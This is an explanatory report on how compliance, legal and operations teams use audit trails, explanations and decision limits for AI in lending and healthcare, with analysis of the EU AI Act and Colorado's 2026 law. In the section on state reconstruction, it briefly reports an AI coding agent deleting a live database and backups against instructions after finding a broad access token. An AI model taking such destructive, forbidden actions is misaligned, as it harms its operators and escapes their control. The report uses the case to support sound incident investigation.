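# Audit trails, explanations and decision limits for AI systems: what compliance, legal and operations need

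## What audit trails, explanations and decision boundaries are

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people, and eventually someone asks them to account for one. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and approvals from which someone can reconstruct a past decision. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output. A decision boundary is the documented line between what a system may decide alone, what it must refer to a person and what it may not do. (Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for the surface that separates one class of data points from another.) Compliance, legal and operations departments do most of the work of producing and using this evidence.

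### One declined application

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and uses two AI models to process them. A scoring model estimates the probability, p, that an applicant will default (fail to repay). A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the applicant's bank statements and drafts the decision letter. The lender decides what to do with each application by comparing p with cut-offs, which it sets by weighing the cost of bad loans against lost business and staff time.

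| Estimated probability of default | What the lender does | Applications a month |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.046 | Approves automatically | 6,000 |
| p from 0.046 to 0.20 | Sends the case to a person | 2,500 |
| p above 0.20 | Declines automatically | 1,500 |

So no employee takes part in 7,500 out of 10,000 decisions. Suppose one applicant gets p = 0.24. The lender automatically declines the application and sends the letter, and the applicant complains.

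The applicant, or later a regulator or a judge, may want to know when the application arrived, what data the models received, what the score was and which letter the lender sent. The audit trail should record this. If they ask why the score was 0.24 and not 0.15, the lender needs an explanation. They may also ask who allowed a machine to turn someone down without a person reviewing the application. To answer that, the lender needs a document setting the limit at 0.20, evidence that someone with the power to approve the limit did so before the decision, and a record that this applicant's p was above it.

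An organisation can have audit trails, explanations or decision boundaries without having the other two. A lender may keep good logs but not know why its model scores people as it does. It may also understand the model well but find that nobody approved the cut-off score.

### What happened

Audit trails are much older than AI. The glossary entry *audit trail* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines one as a chronological record for reconstructing the activities that led to an event, from beginning to result. In a bulletin on computer security, NIST (1997) explained that staff can review the trail after a failure to find out how and when normal operation stopped, and can often tell an operator's mistake from a fault in the system, such as badly tested replacement code.

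In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose adding approvals, waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control) and formal statements of compliance to the same sequence as technical events. Each addition would be recorded with its owner, rationale and scope. They argue that engineers' tools already track code and data versions fairly well but often leave out who approved a change and on what conditions.

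In one hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint comes months later. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was live in that channel, which prompt templates and settings were active, which customers the rollout had reached, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. Many organisations keep these facts in several engineering tools, configuration files and email threads, so staff have to piece the timeline together afterwards.

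Most of the items on that list belong to the configuration, meaning everything that shaped an output at a given time: model version, prompt, retrieved documents, tools, thresholds and later processing. For the declined application, the configuration includes the version of the scoring model, the 0.20 cut-off, the version of the language model, its instructions, and any template or filter that altered the letter afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues ask organisations to keep enough detail to identify when a configuration change could plausibly account for a change in outcomes, but not every low-level setting.

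The word "plausibly" matters because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail shows the order of events, not what caused them. If the lender installed a new scoring model on Monday and declined the applicant on Tuesday, the trail will contain both events in the right order. To find out whether the old model would have approved the loan, someone has to investigate, for example by running the same application through the old version.

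### Why, and by what authority

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. The lender's letters can easily be unfaithful because one model produces the score and another writes the letter. A letter can cite a short credit history when something else pushed p above 0.20, and its fluency is not evidence of whether the stated reason is the real one.

Cut-offs on p determine which cases the system decides alone and which go to a person, but a complete decision boundary also needs prohibitions. The lender would want, for instance, to prohibit the language model from changing an outcome while it drafts the letter. Sending a case to a person also only helps if that person actually reviews it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions, defines meaningful human review as review by a designated person with authority to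 approve, modify or override the decision. That person must have training, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to the output. An employee of the lender who saw only the score and agreed with it 2,500 times a month would not meet this definition.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that Colorado's governor signed the bill on May 14, 2026. The new law replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027.

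### The model, the system and the companies behind them

Strictly, a loan decision comes from an AI system, though people often say "the model declined the loan". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and an architecture (the structure that combines them), while a system is the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Commission also treats an interface as part of a system, so it usually counts an AI agent (software in which a model carries out tasks with some independence) as a system in its own right.

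The lender's scoring model only produces p. A rule outside the model turns 0.24 into a refusal. If a manager lowers the upper cut-off from 0.20 to 0.18, more people get automatic refusals, even though the model's parameters stay the same. An organisation that logs only model versions would have no record of the change. The paper also argues that the blurred line between model and system causes legal problems, because it becomes hard to tell which company's obligations a modification affects.

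Most of those obligations fall on the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the fuller definitions in the European Union's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, so a lender that builds a scoring system for itself and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

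Colorado's law, by contrast, calls the supplier a developer and excludes from that term companies that build a system for internal purposes and do not make it available to others for such decisions. The same lender with the same software would be a deployer there, not a developer. Lawyers therefore have to determine the roles in each jurisdiction before anyone can say who owes which records to whom.

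Questions about one decision also need different evidence from questions about the system as a whole. If the model's estimates are accurate, 76 of every 100 applicants with p = 0.24 would have repaid. The declined applicant may well be one of them, and that would not show that the model had malfunctioned. The lender can test the estimates only by comparing them with outcomes over many loans, and it never sees outcomes for the people it turned away. Even good average accuracy does not show that the lender used the right bank statements for this applicant, or that the letter gave the true reason.

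### Who does what inside the organisation

The operations department runs the process day to day. At the lender, its staff handle applications, work through referred cases and deal with system failures. Compliance works out how laws, regulations and internal policies apply to that process and monitors whether people follow them. Legal advises on what the law requires, negotiates contracts with suppliers and represents the organisation when an applicant or a regulator disputes a decision.

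None of them is obviously responsible for AI. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, noted that it is not always clear who is responsible for managing AI risk, and suggested that companies developing AI adopt the three lines of defense, an arrangement used in other industries. The best-known version, now called the Three Lines Model, is published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a short history by the risk-software company Protecht, Britain's financial regulator observed as early as 2003 that many firms were using "three lines of defence".

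The first line is the business's managers and operating staff, who own the risk and run the controls. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who advise, monitor and challenge the business. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board, not to management. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the IIA issued a new statement of the model on July 8, 2026, which keeps the core structure.

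At the lender, operations belongs in the first line. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) also places the department that develops and operates an AI system there, which would put the team that builds and runs the scoring model in the first line. Compliance is in the second line. Legal is usually there too, though lawyers who draft supplier contracts are arguably just supporting the business.

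The lines describe roles rather than positions on an organisation chart, and the most important boundary for evidence is around internal audit. In its 2020 paper on the model, the IIA states that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. If the lender's head of compliance reviews and approves the 0.20 cut-off, that is a useful challenge, but it remains part of management's decision.

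In practice, the roles often overlap. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* surveyed more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals in late 2025. While 72% said their organisation used the model, 32% said their head of internal audit also had second-line duties. Those duties included compliance in 39% of such cases, or about one in eight of all respondents. Under the IIA's 2020 guidance, internal auditors should not give assurance on work for which they are, or recently were, responsible, so in organisations where the head of internal audit has compliance duties, someone else has to check compliance independently.

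### Documentation, records, audits and assurance

Documentation is what an organisation says about its system. It includes policies, manuals and model cards (published summaries of a model's intended use, tests and limits). Even carefully and honestly written documents can be out of date, since somebody usually compiles them by hand at one moment. A record is what people or software captured at the time of an event. NIST's glossary entry for *audit log* includes the phrase "documentary evidence of specific events". For example, the lender's policy that it declines automatically only above 0.20 is documentation, while the entry with the applicant's p of 0.24, the cut-off then in force and the time of the decision is a record.

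In an audit, someone checks documents, records or the system itself against a set of criteria. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes a compliance audit, for example, as a review of whether an organisation follows its internal policies, external regulations and, where relevant, legal requirements.

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim about a system, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant has tested. The word comes from accountancy, and its usage varies. The UK government uses it for the whole process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy, while the IIA uses it for the auditor's statement. Both tie it to agreed criteria; in the UK guide's words, "without standards we have advice, not assurance." Internal auditors distinguish limited from reasonable assurance according to the nature, timing and extent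 of the work behind it.

Suppose the lender's internal auditor draws 100 of the month's 1,500 automatic declines at random, compares each logged p with the 0.20 cut-off, and finds no errors. How much assurance this gives depends on the sample size. If 43 of the 1,500 declines were faulty, a sample of 100 would still show no errors about one time in twenty. A sample of 300 would have about the same chance of showing none if only 14 were faulty. Either result supports only the claim that the lender applied its cut-off as written, and only if the logged scores are the ones the system used. It doesn't show whether those scores were accurate or whether 0.20 was a sensible cut-off.

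## What compliance, legal and operations each need to know

"The system must be explainable" is a poor requirement because nobody can tell whether a system meets it. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck try to write and check explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants disagreed about what an explanation was, so their requirements were vague and overlapped with others on fairness and transparency. They then struggled to check the requirements, partly because they had no measurable criteria and no legal expert present. These are preliminary findings from one company.

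It is easier to write requirements by starting from a question someone will actually ask, such as the lender's declined applicant asking, "Why did you turn me down?" One resulting requirement is that a complaints handler can retrieve, within two working days and without an engineer's help, the score, the cut-off then in force, the figures the scoring model received and the main reasons for the score. The lender can test this by picking ten old applications and timing the staff.

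The table does the same for typical questions from each department. The law sets some of the times, and the rest are assumptions for the hypothetical lender.

| Function | Typical question | Unit | Time allowed | Reader | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the system follow its rules last quarter? | A period | Weeks | Regulator, board, internal audit | Decisions checked against the cut-offs in force; approval and test results for each change; outcomes by group of applicants |
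| Legal | Can we defend this decision? | One decision | Days to weeks | Applicant, opposing lawyer, judge | That application's inputs, versions, score and cut-off; the reasons for the score; the letter |
| Legal | What must we disclose? | One decision and all records about it | Set by law or a court | Regulator, opposing lawyer | A list of the records that exist, who holds them and which are confidential |
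| Operations | What changed? | The hours or days around the event | Minutes to hours | Engineer on duty | A dated list of configuration changes beside the decline rate |
| Operations | Should we stop the system? | The whole system | Minutes to hours | Manager with authority to stop it | The number of applicants affected per hour; a stopping rule agreed in advance |
| Operations | How do we restore it? | The whole system | Hours | Engineer on duty | The last approved configuration, ready to reinstall, and a test that it works |

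Much of this evidence comes from the same records, but one department's answer is rarely useful to another. For example, compliance's quarterly report will not help a lawyer defend a single decision.

Of the three teams, compliance has the most time and often the most work. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union, four of them in legal and compliance roles. One interviewee, a data scientist at a bank, spent weeks each year on a 200-page report explaining the team's technical workflow in plain language. Others said their tools recorded what had changed in a model but not why, so they had to reconstruct the reasons by hand.

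It is also often unclear what compliance should collect. The consensus among six compliance experts interviewed for *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models assess compliance with AI regulation, was that there is still no universal standard for which materials an assessor should consult. So compliance probably has to agree with its readers beforehand on what to collect. Readers of test reports may also want more than a list of failures. The four practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) needed to know how much of the system the auditors had covered, and whether they could reproduce a failure after attempting a fix.

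### A prompt change on a Tuesday

Suppose the lender's scoring model uses income figures that the language model extracts from bank statements. On Tuesday morning an engineer edits the language model's written instructions (the prompt) so that the model counts only regular salary as income. Applicants with irregular earnings now get a higher p, and automatic declines rise from 15% to 19% of applications. The cut-offs and both models have not changed since Monday.

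Operations has to notice the change first. With 20 working days in a month, the lender receives 500 applications a day and normally declines about 75. On Tuesday it declines 95. Chance alone would produce a day like that about twice a year, so one such day is a reason to investigate but not proof that anything is wrong. After five working days at that rate, the lender would have declined 475 applicants instead of the expected 375, far too many to attribute to chance. Even then, the prompt might not be responsible, since an advertising campaign that attracted riskier applicants could have the same effect. Staff can rerun Tuesday's 500 applications with the old prompt, preferably more than once because a language model's output can vary. If declines fall back to about 75, the prompt is almost certainly the cause.

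Ordinary service monitoring would probably miss this. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 serious incidents over three months on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Automated monitoring detected about 74% of them, but all 156 came with an HTTP error code, meaning that requests were visibly failing. On the lender's Tuesday, every request succeeds and the output looks normal, so the lender needs an alarm on the decline rate itself.

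The AI company Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, after it added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep answers short. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed the change after four days. It was the third of three overlapping faults, and Anthropic writes that users' reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, every change to the system prompt must now pass a broad set of tests.

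At the lender, operations can reinstall the old prompt within minutes. If nobody is sure the prompt is to blame, operations can instead suspend automatic declines and send those cases to people, which would add 95 cases a day to the usual 125. Either is better than waiting for certainty while the lender wrongly declines perhaps 20 people a day. Before restoring the old prompt, staff should save a copy of Tuesday's, because overwriting it would destroy the main evidence of what went wrong.

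Compliance then looks at the period from the change to the repair. It asks who approved the new prompt, whether anyone tested its effect on scores, and whether the extra declines fell mainly on one group of applicants. If the lender treats prompt edits as wording changes that need no approval, the problem is that policy, and the engineer may have followed every rule.

Legal needs the names of the applicants affected. If the repair took five working days, there were 100 more declines than expected, but the lender can't tell from the decline rate which 100 they were. The number of people affected may also differ from 100, because the new prompt may have lowered some scores while raising others, and it may have moved applicants from automatic approval to the review queue. The lender has to rerun all 2,500 applications and compare the results one by one before its lawyers can decide whose case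 to reopen and which letters gave a wrong reason.

### Records that investigators lacked

In the hypothetical mortgage case from Ojewale and colleagues, a committee had approved the chatbot's base model and the data for its further training. That approval could not establish whether the chatbot was working properly months later, when the complaint arrived. The bank needed to know which versions and settings were in use at that point, and who had authorised the deployment and any later fixes. With a complete audit trail, investigators could look up these facts by date, but they could not learn why this customer got unsuitable advice.

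The second scenario starts with a pattern of cases instead of a complaint. A health system introduces NoteAssist, a language model that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care clinicians, who are supposed to check and edit every draft. Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal test results or scans. In many of these cases, the clinician had used NoteAssist.

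The reviewers need to know which version was active at those visits, which templates it used for follow-up plans, and how these changed over time. They also need the risk assessments behind the expansion from a few early adopters to wider use, and information on how well the training and test data covered different areas of medicine. As at the bank, these details are scattered, and some are in the vendor's documents or the settings of the health record software.

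Their list also includes how often clinicians accepted a draft with minimal edits. A log of versions and approvals can't show this, so someone has to decide before the rollout to keep both the draft and the final note, or at least a measure of the difference. Otherwise the hospital can't check whether clinicians follow its policy of reviewing every draft.

The reviewers also need the cases in which nothing went wrong, because an incident file containing only the bad cases cannot show whether NoteAssist makes delayed follow-ups more likely. If clinicians used NoteAssist for 70% of all visits, about 70% of the delayed follow-ups would involve it even if it were harmless.

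Some of the records belong to the vendor, so the hospital's lawyers have to secure access in the contract. The contract can also define what counts as a failure. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study in which lawyers helped design ways to manage the risks of medical AI, suggests including a performance standard that corresponds to concrete harms, so that the hospital can recognise when a legally relevant harm is occurring.

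*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reconstruction that both investigations require. Event reconstruction establishes what happened, while state reconstruction establishes how the system was configured at the time and which access rights, controls and approvals applied. The paper discusses public reports that an AI coding agent at PocketOS deleted a live database and its backups in 2026, despite instructions to leave live systems alone. A log entry would establish that the deletion happened, but to explain it, investigators had to know that the agent had found an access token with very broad permissions.

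Leung and colleagues write about insurance claims, and an insurer is another reader to plan for. Like a court, it will ask what the system was permitted to do and what it did, but it will also ask whether the policy covers the loss.

### What different readers want from an explanation

When companies first adopted methods for explaining models, the explanations mostly stayed with engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. At organisations already using such methods, machine-learning engineers were the most common readers, and they used the explanations to debug their own models. In one finance example, the readers were loan officers. Other departments also wanted explanations. Data scientists at organisations without these methods mentioned internal risk and legal reviews, and one company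 needed explanations to respond to customer complaints.

In *Position*, a newer paper on the state of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. More than half had wanted to debug or improve a model, and only three (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal. These results resemble those of the earlier survey, but they are weak evidence about companies because 71% of respondents worked in academia. More worryingly, 44% had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. If the people who produce explanations can't check them, a compliance officer who receives one probably can't either.

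For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur asked 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to defend the order. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, while ease of understanding decided whether colleagues would use a system. One interviewee had shown a business team plots made with SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The team was used to the coefficients of older statistical models and did not understand the plots, so the interviewee had to translate them into categories the team knew.

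Another interviewee, a consultant who certifies AI systems, adapted the explanation to the reader. A customer might get "no, because your balance is too low". The explanation becomes more technical the further back someone traces the decision, because those readers are developers or auditors.

Tax lawyers found technically generated explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with, according to research cited in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). Using credit scoring as its example, the paper argues that technical details alone give a rejected applicant nothing to act on.

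People investigating a past decision may need a more accurate explanation than other users do, but it can be harder to understand. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that forensic and compliance users need the true reason for a decision and are invested enough in understanding it to put up with a difficult explanation. A customer service agent has neither the time nor the need for such an explanation.

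The lender needs at least three explanations: a sentence for the applicant, a short list of reasons for the employee reviewing a referred case, and a full calculation for the auditor. They can differ in detail, but all of them should come from the same stored calculation. The applicant's lawyer will eventually see more than one, and they may contradict each other if different tools produce them.

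### Where the needs conflict

Someone has to settle conflicts between these needs before an incident, but organisations often leave it unclear who. One analyst told Wang and Groth that the data team had expected legal to review certain procedures, while "Legal thought we were controlling it." In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that 82% of their organisations had someone in-house responsible for compliance with record-keeping processes. When asked who specified what to record, 48 named management, 21 named specialised departments such as audit, fraud and legal, and 18 named project managers or engineers. An owner usually exists, then, but often doesn't specialise in the conflict at hand. The organisation can name an owner in the audit trail for each conflict below, as it would for an approval.

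**Long retention conflicts with data minimisation.** Investigators would like to keep everything, but *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that European data protection law lets organisations keep identifiable personal data only as long as necessary, with limited exceptions. This applies to logs too. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for storing excessive information about erasure requests in its logs. Practitioners told Wang and Groth that even after a record is deleted, traces of it persist in derived data and old training sets.

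Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata instead of raw text where possible, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of sensitive content. This helps, but it limits what the lender can show later. If the lender deletes a bank statement and keeps only the extracted income figure, it can still show how the score followed from that figure, but not whether the language model read the statement correctly, which is what matters after the Tuesday change. A hash would let the lender confirm that a copy supplied by the applicant is the same file, but not recover a lost one. It would be sensible for compliance to set the retention period for each item, and for legal to be able to suspend deletion when a dispute is likely.

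Suppose the engineer had written on Monday, "This may understate freelancers' income." On Wednesday the note would help operations find the fault within minutes, but if disclosed in court, it would be evidence that the lender knew of the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, and argues that companies will tend to suppress such documentation unless rules require it. Legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, is unlikely to cover an engineer's routine notes.

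Employees have their own reasons to avoid records. A physician interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that documenting whether they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect their personal liability. The NoteAssist reviewers would want that kind of record. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23% of respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people changing information in bulk to meet their targets, then changing it back after the audit.

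The lender is better off requiring risk notes than relying on staff to have the courage to write them. The manager who accepts the risk should be responsible for the note and have to answer it in writing, with a reason. Legal can advise on wording, for example to separate facts from speculation, but should not be able to remove the warning. A warning with a reasoned reply is probably easier to defend than one that everyone ignored, and a company that writes nothing down has no written evidence that it was careful.

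More detailed explanations can take longer to produce, and teams differ in how long they can wait. The fraud-blocking system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) handles about 4.2 million transactions a day and has 200 milliseconds to prepare the data, score a transaction and explain the result. Analysts want reasons that help them override mistakes quickly, while compliance officers want to be able to reconstruct any block later. In the interviews by Evite and colleagues, a developer was content to let explanations run overnight, while another interviewee thought nobody would use a model that took an hour. Financial crime investigators had one to three days to clear a case.

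An organisation can often give brief reasons immediately and produce a detailed analysis only for the cases that someone questions. The later analysis requires the inputs and the exact configuration, so whoever sets the retention schedule also limits how much detail will be available. At the lender, compliance and legal should first specify what they must be able to reproduce, and operations should then decide what to compute immediately.

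Operations should also be responsible for deciding when to stop the system, with the authority to do so before anyone knows the cause of the problem. Compliance and legal can insist that staff save the evidence first, but only if this takes minutes. If it takes a day, about 20 more people will be wrongly refused.

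## Legal duties to document, keep records and explain

The lender needs most of these records for its own purposes, but the law also sets minimum requirements, many of which changed in 2026. US bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in April, Colorado replaced its AI law in May, and the European Union postponed the main duties in its AI Act in July. Summaries written in 2025 are therefore out of date on several deadlines and some of the duties.

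### The EU AI Act's technical file and logs

The AI Act puts its heaviest record-keeping duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These are either built into regulated products, such as medical devices, or stand-alone systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, including hiring, education and access to essential services. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, which would include the lender's scoring model.

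The lender's language model probably counts as part of the high-risk system as well. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in 2026, which the lawyer Kowalski (2026) describes in *AI Act*. The draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs influence a decision about a person. The language model extracts the income figures that go into p, so an edit to its prompt would be a change to a high-risk system. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so the lender can't escape the rules by sending more cases to its staff.

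Article 11, as amended in 2026, requires the provider to write technical documentation that demonstrates that the system complies with the Act and gives authorities what they need to check this. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include a description of the system and how the provider developed it, the data, the test results, later changes to the system and the arrangements for human oversight. A lender that builds its own system must write this documentation itself. If it uses another company's language model, Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the supplier will give the lender.

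Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up. The 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are companies that exceed the usual limits for small and medium-sized firms but have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

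The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. It describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The lender therefore has to work out for itself that it should log p, the cut-off and the prompt version.

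The Act's minimum retention period is longer for documentation than for automatic logs. Under Article 18, reproduced in *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must keep the technical documentation, the files on their quality management system, their formal declaration that the system complies and any papers from outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 sets a six-month minimum for automatic logs, according to the online copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, for logs under their control.

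Suppose the lender puts a new system into service on January 10, 2028 and declines an applicant the same day. It must keep the technical file until January 2038, but the six-month minimum for keeping the log of that decision ends in July 2028. If the lender deletes the log then and the applicant complains in September, the lender may still have a full description of its model but no record of the score. The Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer than six months. Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with their other financial-services records, and those rules may require longer retention.

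### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of these duties have not started yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products.

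The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on when it confirmed that technical standards and other support were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. A company can therefore plan around December 2, 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

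Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the lender's present system is still running unchanged in 2029, the lender may not need a technical file for it.

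To rely on this exemption, the lender would have to show what the system looked like on December 2, 2027 and what has changed since. It should store a copy of the configuration on that date and log every later change, including prompt edits. A regulator might dispute whether retraining the scoring model on newer loans is a significant change in design.

### Whether the right to an explanation moved too

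The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

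Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, which contains the amended timetable, sets that date as the Act's general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

Article 86 probably doesn't give anyone an enforceable claim yet. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) contains a presentation in which the Commission told member states that no system is considered high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The presentation concerned the proposal, but the final text kept the structure on which this reasoning relies. A claimant could argue that Annex III identifies the systems well enough by itself, but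 this argument looks weak because Article 86 requires a high-risk system, and being listed in Annex III does not make a system high-risk without Article 6.

The exemption for older systems could have a longer-lasting effect. It exempts them from the whole regulation, not just Chapter III, so on a literal reading it removes the right to an explanation as well as the requirement for a technical file. If the lender used a system unchanged since 2026 to refuse an applicant in 2029, the applicant would then have no claim under Article 86.

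The same applicant may still have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions in its *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR provides an equivalent right.

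Article 86 may still add to the GDPR, whose rules are aimed at decisions made solely by automated means. The lender's 1,500 automatic declines are the clearest examples of such decisions. The GDPR claim is less certain when an employee looks at a referred case and refuses it partly because of the score. Article 86 covers any decision the deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, whether or not an employee was involved.

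### Colorado

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189 less than two weeks after its introduction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill's official page, records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027 in fields such as lending, employment, housing and insurance, if an automated system materially influences them. Material influence means that the system's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, which is clearly true of the lender's score.

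The law excludes communicating decisions, as well as tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. These exclusions probably cover the language model when it drafts a letter, but probably not when it extracts the income figures that determine p.

A developer must give each deployer a description of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, the categories of training data as far as the developer knows them, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. The developer must also announce material updates within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer about them directly.

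Under Colorado's law, a lender that builds its scoring model for internal use is not a developer, so it doesn't have to give anyone this documentation. The law therefore doesn't expressly require anyone to describe that model's training data. The EU would require the same lender to produce a full technical file. Colorado's approach makes some sense if the purpose is to inform developers' customers, because a company that builds its own system has no supplier to question.

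Developers must keep records for at least three years after the record is created, and deployers for at least three years after the decision. At 10,000 decisions a month, the lender would eventually hold records of 360,000 decisions, compared with 60,000 under the EU's six-month minimum.

The law is vaguer about what those records must contain. Deployers must keep whatever is "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance, which may include version identifiers and changelogs, but the law doesn't mention the individual score or the figures behind it. But applicants can ask the lender to correct inaccurate personal data used in the decision, and the lender can hardly do that without knowing which data it used. Applicants can't demand correction of the score itself.

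If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The notice must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data. The duty covers both automatic refusals and refusals by an employee who relied on the score. A lender can use the adverse action notice required by federal credit law for both purposes if it contains everything Colorado requires.

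The Colorado General Assembly also gave companies a trade-secret exception. A deployer may withhold a trade secret but must tell the consumer that it has withheld information. A developer may withhold its secrets from the deployer on similar terms, and the deployer has to pass on details about the system only if it receives them. A loan applicant could therefore get a vague answer because the lender's supplier withheld the details, even if the lender itself withheld nothing.

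The 2024 act would have required deployers to run a risk-management programme and to assess each high-risk system's impact at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. They would also have had to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new law does not require impact assessments, and it does not explicitly require reasons. A lender could apparently tell an applicant that it declined the loan and that a scoring model estimated the risk of default, without explaining why the estimate was high. In lending, the federal notice supplies the reasons, but employers and landlords may have no equivalent duty.

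Some of this may change, because the law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the notices and on consumers' rights by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin. The rules may include standards for describing the system's role and guidance for particular industries.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the company usually gets 60 days to correct it before enforcement begins. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, which suggests there will be few investigations.

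The records may matter more in discrimination cases, which people can still bring under other laws. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. A supplier's update notice could then determine who pays. If the supplier warned in the notice that the model performed badly for applicants with short credit histories and the lender ignored the warning, more of the fault would lie with the lender.

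### Bank guidance in the United States and Canada

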